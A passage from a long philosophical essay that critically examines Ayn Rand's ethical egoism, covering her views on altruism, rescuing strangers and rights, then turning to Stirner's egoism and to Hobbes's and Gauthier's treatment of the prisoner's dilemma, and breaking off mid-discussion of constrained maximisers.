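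The philosopher Douglas Rasmussen argues instead that life is a value because of what it is, whether or not anyone chooses it. This would bind both the suicide bomber and the hedonist. But his argument relies on the observation that living things naturally act to stay alive, and Moen replies that this is biology and not ethics, since our bodies prompt us to do many things we have no duty to do. Rasmussen's version also gives up the part of Rand's theory that best suited the sovereign individual, because it gives people an obligation they never chose.

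### Three accounts of what "life" means

What it means to choose to live depends on what Rand meant by "life". Badhwar and Long find three accounts in her writings: literal survival, survival as a rational being, and happiness in the eudaimonist sense.

David Kelley, Gotthelf and Tara Smith hold that the final end is literal survival. This reading keeps the link with biology, since an amoeba and an engineer then have the same ultimate value. It also makes Rand's fifth step plausible, because people do depend on knowledge that somebody had to work out. But Rand's virtues are hard to justify on this reading. Huemer grants that someone who isn't generally rational will probably die, but it doesn't follow that anyone needs to be rational all the time. Badhwar and Long remark that if survival required everything on Rand's list of virtues, the human species would have died out long ago. Several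 of her own heroes, including John Galt, are ready to risk death for the things that make their lives worth living.

Parasites, people who live by force or fraud, are a harder problem. Rand argued that they cannot keep it up, but they only need to do so for one lifetime, and as Nozick observed, "new hosts come along." Mao Zedong, for example, whose rule depended on terror, lived to 82.

Nozick then considered whether parasitism could instead be wrong because it works only if other people do not practise it. He thought this argument hard to state precisely and hard to fit into Rand's theory. Binswanger thought it needed only a small correction. He argued that all human beings have the same basic means of survival, so if two people live by fundamentally different principles, at least one is mistaken. That must be the parasite, who depends on others not living as he does.

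Whether a burglar and his victim follow different principles depends on how one describes those principles. The burglar lives by stealing and his victim by working, but if both are doing whatever is most likely to keep them alive, they follow the same principle in different circumstances. Binswanger acknowledged questions about how abstract a principle has to be, but did not think they put the argument in doubt. If survival is the only goal, however, the more abstract description seems the right one, and it gives no grounds for condemning the burglar.

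Anyone who thinks Mao lived long but not well will want to read "survival qua man" as a kind of life worth having in itself. On this reading, thinking, working and self-respect are part of living as a human being as well as ways of staying alive. Rand encouraged this reading when she called the three cardinal values both "the means to and the realization of" one's ultimate value. Rasmussen relies on the same idea when he allows that death can be better than a life with no chance of being properly human.

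This reading explains the virtues much better, but they no longer follow from Rand's premises. Huemer objects that she changed what she meant by "life" partway through the argument. Her early steps concern existence or nonexistence. If that is what "life" means, her argument supports only staying alive. If "life" means the life proper to a rational being throughout, the early steps are false, because a mushroom does not aim at a rational life. She also gave no way to tell what is "proper" to a rational being. If the test is survival, the burglar passes. If the test is something other than life, then life is not the standard. If the test is the life proper to a rational being, the definition is circular.

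Binswanger replies in his letter that the standard has to be general only because people cannot see the future. If you knew how each choice would affect your life, you could take the best one. Since you don't, you rely on principles about what human beings need, just as a doctor judges your health by what is known of human health. This reply avoids the change of subject, but it turns "survival qua man" into a set of rules for staying alive, and such rules have exceptions. For example, a doctor who finds that a patient thrives on an unusual diet should not change it.

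The Ayn Rand Society's Check Your Premises offers a different reply, drawn from Gotthelf. It holds that there is no such thing as bare survival, because whatever exists must exist as something in particular. A human being can only survive as a human being, so survival, survival as a rational being and happiness need not be rival goals. Moen says this is true in one sense, since a person who tried to live like a snail or a bed bug would soon die. But Mao's life was also one of the lives open to human beings, and Rand needed a reason to rank those lives.

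Nozick also raised a weaker objection to this part of the argument. He asked why rationality should be the distinctive human characteristic, given that people differ from other animals in many ways and we might discover rational beings elsewhere. A contributor to Conjectures and Refutations answered that if dolphins turned out to be intelligent, the same ethics would apply to them. This is surely right. Rand emphasised reason because people live by it, and it would be just as useful to dolphins if they had it.

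Mack, Badhwar, Long, Tibor Machan, Lester Hunt, Rasmussen and Douglas Den Uyl think the most plausible final end in Rand's writings is happiness, meaning emotional fulfilment in a life of worthwhile activity. Rand wrote that achieving one's own happiness is a person's "highest moral purpose", and this reading makes sense of choices that the survival reading gets wrong. Suppose a disease will kill you in two years, painlessly until the last days. A medicine would give you two or three more months, but it would cost three-quarters of your salary and make you constantly nauseous. Moen thinks you might well refuse it, and that you could hardly do so if life as such were the ultimate value.

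Rand said that happiness could be the purpose of ethics but not its standard, because emotions depend on the values a person already holds. Moen gives the example of a man who grew up believing that homosexuality is disgraceful and then learns that his best friend is gay. If he acts on his feelings, he may end a valuable friendship. If he reconsiders his beliefs, his feelings will probably change too. So a person might do best by aiming at what serves his life and letting happiness come as a result. Moen suggests that this was Rand's view, and he thinks that whether it is true is a question for psychologists.

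If happiness is the ultimate value, nobody needs to choose it in the way that Rand thought people choose life. Moen says he simply acknowledges that happiness is better for him than suffering, and could not do otherwise. The same is true of anyone who can suffer, so the argument also applies to people who do not choose life. But Rand's second, third and fourth steps then add very little to the argument. Things matter to us because we can be happy or miserable, and the alternative of life or death matters mostly because the dead can be neither.

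### Where the egoism comes in

Even if Rand's defenders are right about everything so far, and each person's own life is his or her only ultimate value, it does not follow that people should serve only their own lives. Huemer points out that this conclusion requires another premise, that everyone should always do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself or herself. That premise is egoism, which the argument was supposed to prove. Huemer imagines an altruist who accepts Rand's account of value and thanks her for it, because he had been trying to give other people pleasure and now sees that he should have been serving their lives.

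One reply is that Rand's definition of value already excludes this, since if Anna's life is a value only to Anna, Ben seems to have no reason to promote it. Huemer objects that Rand merely assumed that everything good must be good for somebody. Her assumption is easier to defend than he allows, because many people who are not egoists find it hard to accept the English philosopher G. E. Moore's view that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody ever saw it. But Rand needed more than this assumption. Calling something good for Anna identifies who benefits, but not who has a reason to act. A vaccine is good for the child who receives it, and her father has a reason to take her to the clinic. An egoist may answer that his reason is his own love for her. Perhaps it is, but this is a further claim about reasons, and it does not follow from the fact that the vaccine is good for the child and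 not for him.

Binswanger's account of the choice to live suggests another reply. If "ought" only means "must, in order to reach the end you have chosen", Rand does not need Huemer's extra premise. Someone who has chosen his own life as his ultimate end ought to do whatever promotes it. This argument is valid, but it leads to egoism only because he chose his own life. By the same reasoning, a mother who chose her children's lives as her ultimate end ought to do whatever promotes theirs. Binswanger would say that her choice is not fundamental, because she has to be alive before she can choose to serve anybody. She does have to be alive first, but it does not follow that her own life must be her ultimate end.

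None of the three readings avoids this problem. If the end is survival, Rand has good advice for people who already care most about their own survival, but no argument for anyone else. If the end is the life proper to a rational being, the argument depends on what such a life involves, and Kant began from much the same question and concluded that we have a duty to help others.

Happiness is the most promising starting point, since almost everyone already believes that their own happiness matters. But every other person can say the same, and knowing that my suffering is bad for me gives me no reason to think that the stranger's suffering is no concern of mine. A eudaimonist can go further and recommend the easy rescue as part of the rescuer's own flourishing. That is still egoism, but it depends on counting concern for strangers as part of a good life. A eudaimonist who left that concern out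 would need a reason, and Rand's premises about life and death do not provide one.

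## Rand on altruism, helping strangers and rights

Rand, an egoist, rejected any duty to serve other people, but she thought it right to save a drowning stranger when the danger is small, and she condemned robbery and murder as firmly as most moralists do. If people should act only for their own benefit, both the rescue and the ban on robbery need explaining.

### What Rand meant by altruism and sacrifice

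Rand's fullest definition of altruism comes from her lecture "Faith and Force", which the Ayn Rand Institute quotes on its website. The basic principle of altruism, she said, is that people have no right to exist for their own sake, that only service to others justifies their existence, and that self-sacrifice is their highest duty. She told her audience not to confuse this with kindness or good will. Her question about a beggar was whether you have "the right to exist without giving him that dime", not whether you should give it.

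Her first complaint was that nobody had ever given a good reason for this principle. In *Atlas Shrugged*, John Galt asks why it should be immoral to enjoy a cake yourself but moral to provide the same enjoyment to somebody else. This is a good challenge to Comte, who let people satisfy their appetites only so that they could serve others, but it does not support egoism. The natural answer is the impartialist one, that the enjoyment matters equally whoever has it. An egoist thinks that only his own enjoyment gives him a reason to act, so he also has to explain why it matters so much who eats the cake.

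Rand's other complaint was that altruists decide who should benefit from an action before they have worked out what a benefit is. George H. Smith points out that she thought traditional egoists made the same mistake. Peter Keating, an architect in *The Fountainhead* who will do anything to advance his career, is an egoist in the traditional sense, but Rand called him selfless. She thought a selfish act has to serve your real interests, which you discover by reason, and not just be intended to benefit you.

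Rand still held that the person who acts must always be the one who benefits. Any other arrangement sacrifices some people to others, according to a passage the Ayn Rand Institute quotes. This is not true of voluntary gifts. If you pay for a stranger's medicine and barely notice the cost, nobody has sacrificed you.

Rand defined sacrifice as giving up a greater value for a lesser one, or for something of no value. The Ayn Rand Institute quotes Galt's examples. Exchanging a dollar for a penny is a sacrifice, but the reverse is not. Giving your bottle of milk to your own starving child is not a sacrifice, but giving it to your neighbour's child and letting your own die is. A mother who buys food for her child instead of a hat for herself makes no sacrifice if she values the child more, but she does if she would prefer the hat and feeds the child only out of duty.

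Rand's ban on sacrifice is milder than it sounds, because she defines sacrifice as giving up what matters more for what matters less. Most people would say that parents who go without things for their children are making sacrifices, but by her definition they are not if their children matter more to them. Comte could have accepted the ban, since he thought that Humanity mattered more than the individual. He and Rand disagree about what should matter most to you, and her definition does not settle that.

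If Rand's rule applied to whatever preferences people happen to have, the mother who prefers the hat ought to buy it. Rand avoided this result by requiring people to have rational values, so she could call the mother's preference irrational. But she also needed to show that it is irrational for a doctor to care more about stopping an epidemic than about her own safety. If the doctor's priorities are rational, she makes no sacrifice in Rand's sense when she risks her life for strangers.

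### When to help a stranger

In *The Ethics of Emergencies* (1963), Rand explained how much help an egoist should give. She began by complaining that people approach ethics by asking whether to risk their lives for a drowning man, as if life consisted mainly of disasters. The complaint is fair against any moral theory that covers only emergencies, because rescue cases don't help anyone choose a career. But unusual cases can still reveal what someone thinks matters, and Rand went on to use several.

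Rand held that the time, money and effort you give other people, and the risks you take for them, should be proportionate to their value to your own happiness. Suppose a man passionately in love with his wife can spend his fortune either on curing her of a dangerous illness or on saving ten other women who mean nothing to him. Rand thought altruism would require him to save the ten. She thought he should save his wife, because the money is his and his own happiness is his highest moral purpose. He makes no sacrifice in doing so, since nothing else he could buy is worth as much to him.

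An impartialist would indeed find it hard to justify letting ten women die to save one. But many people who think that strangers matter also think a husband may put his wife first, and they disagree with Rand only about the reason. She wrote that the one thing that distinguishes the wife from the other ten is her value to her husband, but he has also promised to look after her. That promise matters most if he no longer loves her, because Rand's rule then gives him much less reason to pay for the cure.

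Rand held that you should try to rescue a drowning stranger only if the danger to your own life is minimal. If the danger is great, she thought the attempt would be immoral, because only someone who lacked self-esteem would value a random stranger's life as highly as his own. So she would tell you to attempt the rescue if it only meant getting your clothes wet. In the version with an even chance of dying, others say that you need not jump in, but she would condemn you if you did. Most people would call someone who died in such an attempt a hero. She did not explicitly say whether you should attempt a rescue that would lose you a month's wages. Badhwar and Long, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take her to mean that the risk to your well-being must be minimal too, which would probably rule it out.

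Rand thought that you could be willing to die to save a drowning person you love, because life without that person might be unbearable. This gives you a reason only if you would find your grief worse than death, and many people who lose a husband or wife eventually find life worth living again. Someone who knew he would recover would have no such reason, though he might love his wife just as much.

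An egoist also needs a reason to save a stranger at all. Rand argued that we owe strangers a general respect and good will because of their potential value. They can achieve the same virtues as we can, so we should show them good will unless they turn out to be evil. She quoted Nathaniel Branden's remark that in revering living things, people "are revering their own life". But in the drowning case, the stranger can never do anything for you, however virtuous he turns out to be. If his life still gives you a reason to save him, that seems to be because it is valuable to him or valuable in itself, and neither is a benefit to you.

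Rand thought that people should help strangers only in emergencies. She defined an emergency as an unchosen, unexpected event, limited in time, that makes human survival impossible, such as a flood, a fire or a shipwreck. In her example, a passenger on a sinking ship who values human life should help to save the others, but he should not give up his own life to do so. Once they reach the shore, he need not rescue them from poverty, ignorance or neurosis, or spend his life looking for other shipwrecks.

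Rand took a slightly different view of a neighbour who is ill and has no money. She considered poverty and illness normal risks of life, not emergencies, but held that because the man is temporarily helpless, you may bring him food and medicine if you can afford it, or collect money from the other neighbours. You need not go on supporting him afterwards. She wrote that you "should" help the passengers but only that you "may" help the neighbour, and she described helping him as an act of good will, not duty.

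This distinction does not depend on how badly someone needs help. A man dying of an illness that he cannot afford to treat may be in as much danger as a man in the water. Rand drew the distinction because she thought people have to choose goals and pursue them over many years, which they cannot do if anyone else's misfortune can interrupt them. Emergencies are rare and soon over, so helping in them leaves people's plans mostly intact. She cited the fortunes that insurance companies make as evidence that disasters are exceptional.

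The argument works well against a duty to relieve all suffering, which would leave nobody time for anything else, but not against a limited duty. Someone who gives away a fixed part of his income every year can still plan his life, just as people plan around paying rent. Insurers' profits do not show that poverty and illness are rare, since insurers mostly cover people who can afford the premiums. Badhwar and Long add that Rand later wrote that people unable to work must rely on voluntary charity, which implies that it is proper to support some strangers who are not in emergencies.

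### Whether this is a duty of aid

Rand consistently denied that charity is a duty. "I regard charity as a marginal issue," she said in a 1964 interview. *Objectivists on Benevolence* (Kinsella, 2010) includes a complaint about her tone, on the ground that nobody should need permission to be kind. She was harsher about choosing alms-giving as a full-time profession, which she called "morally evil" in a letter to the philosopher John Hospers (*To John Hospers*).

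Yet she also wrote that people who "would not lift a finger" to help a man or a dog mangled by a hit-and-run driver are psychopaths. She blamed altruism for producing them. She thought they had accepted the idea that helping others always means sacrificing yourself, and had rebelled by refusing to help anyone. Badhwar and Long conclude that on her view helping a stranger is not always optional. If you deserve moral contempt for refusing to save a drowning stranger, Rand seems to accept a duty to help, though she does not call it one.

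A defender of Rand could reply that her advice to help, like every other "must" in her ethics, is conditional, and that it applies only to people who value human life. She also never suggested that you owe the rescue to the stranger. In her view, if you fail to attempt it, you betray your own values but do not wrong him.

The second part of this reply identifies a real difference, since Rand's view is compatible with the kind of sovereignty in which nobody has any moral claim on your life, and most accounts of a duty of aid are not. The first part is weaker. If the advice applies only to people who value human life, then someone who does not value it does nothing wrong by walking past, and Rand had no basis for condemning him. If everyone ought to value human life, then the advice applies to everyone, and it is hard to see how it differs from a duty.

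Rand could not tolerate a demand for help. In a passage that The Atlas Society's *Ayn Rand and Altruism, Part 5* (2018) quotes, Galt says that it is never proper to help a man who claims your help as his right. Helping is proper if you want to help because of your "selfish pleasure in the value of his person and his struggle". Taken literally, this would make it wrong to rescue a drowning man who shouted that you had a duty to save him. Rand probably meant only that you should never accept such a claim as your reason for helping. But the condition that you take pleasure in the value of his person does not suit strangers, since you know nothing about them.

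Badhwar and Long also ask why Rand counted kindness and generosity as minor virtues even when the person deserves help and you can afford to give it. One possible reason is that generosity, unlike honesty, is not required at all times. Another is that she thought of human beings mainly as people who act rather than people to whom things happen. Her heroes are nonetheless often kind. In *The Fountainhead*, the architect Howard Roark rescues a young sculptor from despair without being asked, and later helps his old rival Keating without reproaching him. Rand herself could be very generous to strangers.

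### Whether she attacked a straw man

The philosophers James Rachels and Antony Flew objected that altruism does not mean abject self-sacrifice. Most people who call themselves altruists think we should care about others and help them to some extent, but have never supposed that they have no right to exist for their own sake. If so, Rand refuted a view that hardly anyone holds.

Smith replies that one very important person, Comte, did hold this view. In the first part of his series, Smith describes Rand's account of altruism as "a virtual negative image" of Comte's. He doubts that she read much Comte, although her magazine *The Objectivist* printed two long passages from the *Catechism* in 1971 in a column called "Horror File". Comte and Rand both thought that altruism differs from benevolence, because benevolent people can choose whom to help and when, while altruism requires everyone to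 put others first regardless of how they feel. Diana Hsieh, who defends Rand, writes in *Egoism Explained* that Rachels's textbook ignores Rand's actual argument for egoism and attributes to her an argument against altruism that he invented.

Smith is right about Comte, but Rand also listed Kant, the American philosopher John Dewey and the political philosopher John Rawls among altruism's theoreticians, and none of them taught that people should live only for others. She also blamed altruism for the welfare state and the Soviet Union. Her description of altruism is a straw man if it is meant to cover everyone who believes in a duty to help.

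Rand knew that most people "do not accept or practice either side" of the choice between sacrificing themselves and caring about nobody, but she thought this left them confused about how much help to give. Her remarks about the beggar suggest a better argument than the charge of confusion. If one beggar's need obliges you to give him a dime, the next beggar's need obliges you to give another, and you end up buying your life "dime by dime". This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only other people's needs count. If your own needs count too, you may stop at some point, because each dime you give leaves you with less for yourself. It may be hard to say exactly where that point is.

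Rand's case against strict altruism gives egoism very little support, because it does not address the views between the two. Mill rejected Comte's duty to live for others for some of the same reasons as Rand, but still thought everyone had a duty to help to some degree.

### Force, and two people who want the same job

Rand held that egoists may refuse to support strangers but may not rob them. In *Man's Rights* (1963), she defined a right as a moral principle that sanctions a person's freedom to act among other people. She considered the right to one's own life fundamental, and defined it as the freedom to do what a rational being must to support and enjoy that life. A person's rights require others only to refrain from violating them. Rand thought rights could be violated only by force, and she counted fraud as an indirect kind of force. In her view, nobody may start using force, and governments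 may use it only against those who have done so.

Rand concluded that nobody has a right to a job, a home or medical care. She thought the question "At whose expense?" exposes the flaw in every such claim. If some people have a right to what others produce, she argued, the producers are slaves. The drowning stranger therefore has no right to be rescued, only a right not to be pushed in.

An egoist will want to know why he should respect these rights when violating them would pay. Rand's main answer was that it never does pay, because the interests of rational people do not conflict. Rand, in *The 'Conflicts' of Men's Interests*, discussed two men who apply for the same job when only one can have it. She gave four reasons for thinking that neither man's gain comes at the other's expense:

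- **Reality.** Wanting the job does not prove that getting it is in your interest, or that you deserve it.
- **Context.** The job exists only because a business exists that can attract more than one applicant. A business with a single applicant for its jobs would have to close, so both men benefit from the competition.
- **Responsibility.** Nobody is entitled to want a result without considering what would have to happen to produce it.
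- **Effort.** If the employer chooses rationally, the winner has earned the job, and the loser never had a claim to it.

Rand limited the argument to rational people in a free society.

The point about context is good, because both men are better off in a world where employers can choose between applicants. The loser should not want to give that up. But he can have an interest in the system without having an interest in each of its results, and he would still have been better off with the job.

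Badhwar and Long sharpen the difficulty by supposing that the two applicants are equally qualified and the employer tosses a coin. Neither applicant wants anything irrational or has earned the job more than the other, but only one gets it. Rand never discussed this case. She did say that a rational man may need a job but never needs one particular job, and the loser may well find another. But he might have to wait for months, and he would have been better off if he had won the toss.

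Badhwar and Long do not think that a conflict of interests between two job applicants undermines Rand's theory of rights. Neither applicant has a right to the job, so their interests can conflict without their rights conflicting. This is true, but an egoist who lost the job and could get it by secretly threatening the winner would still need a reason not to. The argument that the applicants' interests never conflict was supposed to provide that reason.

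In *The Winnowing of Ayn Rand* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Long defends Rand's claim that people's real interests do not conflict by arguing that nearly every major moral philosopher agreed with it for two thousand years, from Socrates onwards. But most of them thought that virtue was a central part of a person's good, and one person's virtue does not leave less for anyone else. Rand's idea of a good life gives a much larger place to careers and property, and two people can want the same job or property.

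### Why respect another person's life

Even if interests rarely conflict, Rand's theory of value makes it hard to explain what is wrong with killing someone. She held that every human being is an end in himself and that nobody may sacrifice one person to another. Huemer asks whether this means each life is an end for the person who lives it or for everyone.

If Anna's life is an end only for Anna, then Ben has no reason to respect it except as a means to his own life, and he should kill her if doing so would benefit him. If her life is instead an end in itself for everyone, then Ben has a reason not to kill her, but that contradicts Rand's view that things are valuable only to particular people. Huemer adds that Ben then also seems to have a reason to promote Anna's life for its own sake, which Rand denied.

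Huemer illustrates the problem with a case where you could gain a net benefit worth a dime by torturing and killing five hundred people. If egoism is true, you should do it. Objectivists usually answer that nobody would ever benefit from this. In Cato Unbound's *Why Ayn Rand?* (2010), Huemer replies that this makes it a matter of luck that egoists should not murder people, since murder would be praiseworthy if it ever did benefit them. He also thinks defenders of liberty should drop egoism, because it is much easier to persuade someone that other people are not his to use than to persuade him first that he should always be selfish and then that theft is never in his interest.

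According to Badhwar and Long, Mack and Flew objected that in realistic circumstances people may need to violate someone else's rights in order to survive. For example, a man might be able to steal a medicine he needs but can't afford. If he should still respect his neighbour's property, the reason must be something other than his own survival. Mack concluded that Rand wavered between treating morality as a means to survival and treating it as binding in its own right.

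Rand gave the psychological answer that someone who cheats has to keep up a pretence, lives in fear of discovery and depends on the people he fools. This is often true, and is a good reason not to cheat habitually. But some people forget their misdeeds or forgive themselves easily, and a small injustice can bring a large reward. Long (2020), in *From Defiant Egoist to Submissive Citizen*, compares a rule that is only a strategy to a satellite navigation system, which usually shows you the fastest route but which you have no reason to follow when you can see a faster one.

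Other defenders have tried to show that an egoist has reasons to stick to the rule even then. Lester Hunt suggests that egoists who want to cooperate would do better if they all learned to regard individuals as sacred. Long replies that this may work in practice but not in theory, since an egoist who understood why he had this attitude would see that it was sometimes mistaken. Darryl Wright argues that force paralyses the mind of the person who suffers it. That explains why the victim should object, but an egoist considering force needs to know how using it would affect his own life.

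The best reply is the eudaimonist one, that respecting others is part of a good life rather than a means to it. Roark would not cheat a client even if he were sure to get away with it, because he would be living off other people's work and could not admire himself. No amount of money could compensate him, since he would be giving up part of what he wanted the money for. Douglas Rasmussen, in Cato Unbound's *Rand's Philosophic Thought* (2010), agrees that Huemer's criticisms succeed against those who think Rand valued virtue only for its results, but he rejects that reading of her.

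A eudaimonist must explain why respecting others belongs in a good life. Long argues that the ability to reason explains more about human beings than any other ability, so a life is more fully human the more it expresses reason. On this view, people who persuade others express reason more fully than people who threaten them, and so live better by their own standard. But a clever dictator may reason a great deal, about his ends as well as his means. Long needs the further claim that reason requires us to treat other people as partners in reasoning, and someone who accepts this has already accepted that other people do not exist merely for his use.

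Objectivists have replied that Long misunderstands how Rand related means to ends (*Virtue and the Realization of Human Life*, The Objective Standard, 2010). The philosopher Gregory Salmieri compares virtue to photosynthesis, which keeps a plant alive but is also part of what a plant's life consists of. Photosynthesis is therefore both a means and part of the end, and Salmieri thinks the same is true of virtue in a human life. Long answers that a plant dies if it stops photosynthesising, but people who use force on others often go on living.

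### The wrong reason

Badhwar and Long prefer the eudaimonist reading of Rand, on which treating others justly is part of the agent's own flourishing. However, they think that even if this is always true, it gives the wrong reason for being just. Their example is spitefully stepping on someone's gouty toes. An egoist has to say that you should not do this because spite and injustice are bad for you. But stepping on the toes is unjust only because it hurts the other person. If it cured the gout and you did it for that reason, it would not be unjust. Any harm to your character therefore depends on the harm to the other person, which is also why you should apologise to that person and not to yourself.

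Rand's own examples have the same problem. In *The Ethics of Emergencies*, she described a man who could have saved his drowning wife but panicked, let her drown and spent the rest of his life in misery. Rand condemned him for "treason to himself and to his own values". He may well have betrayed his values, but any account of what he did wrong should start with his wife's death.

A eudaimonist can reply that an egoistic justification need not be anyone's motive. Your own flourishing might explain why you should be the kind of person who cares about others, even though you think only of them when you act. Badhwar and Long find no sign that Rand would have accepted this separation. The reply also fails to answer the objection about the toes, which concerns what makes the act wrong, not what the agent is thinking.

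The eudaimonist would do better to say that flourishing includes recognising what other people are and treating them accordingly. The reason not to step on someone's toes is then that it would hurt that person, and you live better because you respond to that reason. This seems right, but it is no longer ethical egoism, which holds that acts are right *because* they serve the agent. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians concludes that Rand was probably a follower of Aristotle with unusual views about altruism, and not really an egoist. Huemer (2002), in *Is Benevolent Egoism Coherent?*, also suggests that she may not have been an egoist in the usual sense, because her positions fit much better with the rule against sacrificing others than with egoism.

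Rand's politics could be defended without her egoism. Someone can hold that other people are ends in themselves, and that this forbids you to use them but does not require you to help them. This view answers Huemer's question about promoting a neighbour's life, since you can respect a person without taking charge of his welfare. But the reason for your restraint is then the other person and not your own good. Rand would need to explain why whatever makes it wrong to push the stranger into the river gives you no reason to pull him out. Her question "At whose expense?" is a good reply to someone who wants you to support him for life, but a much weaker one when rescuing the stranger would only get your trousers wet.

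## Egoism without Rand: Stirner's self-assertion and duties by agreement

Rand had trouble explaining why you must not push the stranger into the river but need not pull him out. Max Stirner (1806–1856), a German schoolteacher whose real name was Johann Caspar Schmidt, avoided the difficulty by denying both duties. In *The Ego and Its Own* (1844) he rejected all duties to others and to oneself, as well as the rights Rand relied on. Other egoists have tried to show that people who care only about themselves have good reason to accept duties, because they do badly without cooperation. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave the most careful version of this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), starting from a problem that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had described in 1651.

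### Ownness

Stirner wrote against the radical critics of religion in his Berlin circle, and above all against the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach. Feuerbach had argued that people invented God by projecting human qualities such as love and wisdom onto an imaginary being, and that they should honour those qualities in humanity instead. Stirner called this a "change of masters", because someone who serves Man instead of God still has something above him that tells him what he ought to be. He thought the new master was worse, because it ruled unbelievers as well as believers, and because it is harder to hide from your own conscience than from a God in heaven. Comte's religion of Humanity fits this description even better than Feuerbach's philosophy. Stirner later reprinted passages from Comte in his *History of Reaction*.

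Stirner wanted people to have what he called *Eigenheit*, or "ownness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Stirner* explains this as a kind of self-rule. You have it only if neither other people nor your own appetites replace your judgement. A miser who gives up everything to get rich serves only himself, yet Stirner considered him a slave to a single passion.

Ownness is therefore not self-interest in the usual sense, and Stirner was not a psychological egoist. He discussed a young woman who gives up the man she loves because her family disapproves. Stirner rejected the argument that she was still selfish because she must have preferred to please her family. If she knew that she was submitting to a higher power, he thought, she acted from piety. He also does not quite fit the definition of an ethical egoist, who thinks it morally right to serve your own interest, because he thought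 moral rightness was one more master. A later translation of Stirner, *The Unique and Its Property*, drops the word "ego" because the first English translator had used it for three different German words, including the ordinary word for "I".

Stirner rejected the view, held by most people who value independence, that you can bind yourself by a promise and remain free because the choice was yours. If I must do today what I decided yesterday, he argued, then I am subject to my past decision, and "because I was a fool yesterday I must remain such". He applied this even to a law that every citizen had voted for. In his view, an egoist may keep his word if it suits him, but he owes it to nobody and should have the courage to lie.

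If your promises do not bind you, however, others have little reason to lend you money or plan around what you say you will do. Stirner advertised in a newspaper for a loan in 1846 and later went to prison twice for debt. He could reply that lenders rely on courts and borrowers' fear of them, not on borrowers' consciences. That is often true, but it makes the egoist depend on the state, which Stirner regarded as the enemy of every individual's will.

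Stirner also seems to have kept a duty to oneself without admitting it. He praised people who master their appetites and called the young woman weak, so he apparently held up an ideal people ought to meet. His best defence is that something can be admirable without being owed, as we can admire a pianist without thinking that everybody has to practise. But Stirner ranked ownness above every other good with little argument. Suppose a woman would rather belong to a family that can count on her than be completely independent. Stirner could call her weak, but he couldn't call her wrong, because he had ruled out any standard above her own will.

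### The union of egoists

Stirner thought egoists would form a "union of egoists", a loose association that lasts only as long as it is useful to each member. His two examples are children who meet in the street and start to play together, and a man who runs into some friends and goes for a drink with them. They do this because they expect to enjoy it, not out of loyalty. These are good examples of people getting along without duties, but nobody in them relies on anyone for anything important. Somebody may lose a house if a partner in a business or a marriage leaves as easily as a child leaves a game.

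Stirner thought love would survive too. An egoist may give something up to please the person he loves, because her pleasure increases his own, and he will stop when it no longer makes him happy. Many people enjoy helping those they love, but they usually also want the other person to do well even when they gain nothing themselves. A husband who stopped caring about his wife once her illness became tiresome would seem never to have loved her very much.

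Outside such attachments, Stirner described other people as the egoist's "property". He meant that there are no moral limits on what the egoist may do with them, not that the egoist legally owns them, which would involve rights that others must respect. "We owe each other nothing," he wrote, and he declined to condemn a widow who strangles her child or a murderer who no longer thinks of murder as wrong. He said he would publish his ideas even if they led to terrible wars.

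Stirner held three of the four claims that people make when they call themselves sovereign, each in its strongest form. He judged for himself, nobody had any moral claim on his life, and he had no duties, not even those he had accepted. This is probably the most complete claim to individual sovereignty that anyone has made. But he could not hold the remaining claim, that nobody *may* force him, because if nobody has duties, nobody has a duty to leave him alone. Others are as free to use him as he is to use them, which he admitted when he described them as "my food, even as I am fed upon" by them.

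On Stirner's view, you may therefore rescue a drowning stranger, let him drown, or push him in yourself, and he may do the same to you. The position is consistent, and appealing to the stranger's rights cannot refute it. But an egoist might reasonably ask whether living among people who think this way would be good for him.

### Hobbes and the prisoner's dilemma

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagined people with no government, each with a right to do whatever they thought would help them stay alive. Even those who wanted peace would have reason to attack first, because they could not trust their neighbours to hold back. He thought life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

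A common modern reading treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other. Suppose Anna and Ben can each disarm ("cooperate") or stay armed ("defect"). Exploiting someone who has disarmed is worth 1, peace 2/3, an armed stand-off 1/3, and being exploited 0. Anna's result comes first in each pair.

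| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Anna defects** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 1 by defecting and 2/3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1/3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So she defects, Ben reasons the same way, and each gets 1/3 when both could have had 2/3. Promising to disarm does not help, since each would gain by breaking the promise.

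Hobbes's solution was a ruler with enough power to punish anyone who broke an agreement. This changes the payoffs, because exploiting Ben is no longer worth 1 to Anna if she will hang for it. But people must give up much of their sovereignty to get such a ruler. The solution also does not answer the Foole, a character in *Leviathan* who asks why he should keep an agreement when he can profit by breaking it. Hobbes warned that the Foole could not count on getting away with it, but the Foole may still think that he can on a particular occasion.

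Gauthier wanted to show that the Foole is irrational even when there is no policeman. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) defines an egoist broadly, as anyone who tries to get as much as possible of whatever he or she values, when those values do not depend on what others value. The dilemma does not come from greed, since two mothers who each care only about their own child could face it too.

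Gauthier thought that egoism works perfectly well in an ideal market, where each buyer takes prices as given and gets the best deal. It runs into difficulty when people have to respond to each other. He considered the charge that egoism then becomes inconsistent because people cannot all follow its advice. Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane does. Whether each goes or stays home, one of them will wish to have chosen differently. They can still both follow egoism's advice if they leave their decisions to chance. With the preferences Gauthier assigned to them, if Jane goes with probability 2/7 and Brian with probability 3/5, neither can expect to do better by changing their own odds. He concluded that the charge was not proven. The prisoner's dilemma is worse for egoism, because Anna and Ben both follow its advice correctly and both end up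 worse off.

### When it pays to be a cooperator

Gauthier asked what kind of person it is best to be. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will get her the most. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, and otherwise looks after herself. The full definition also requires that the terms be roughly fair and leave her better off than if nobody cooperated. Anna and Ben are in the same position, so fairness is not a problem here.

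If Anna is a constrained maximiser and knows that Ben will cooperate, she cooperates too and gets 2/3, though she could have had 1 by defecting. A shopkeeper who is honest because cheats lose customers makes no such sacrifice, so he is a prudent straightforward maximiser.

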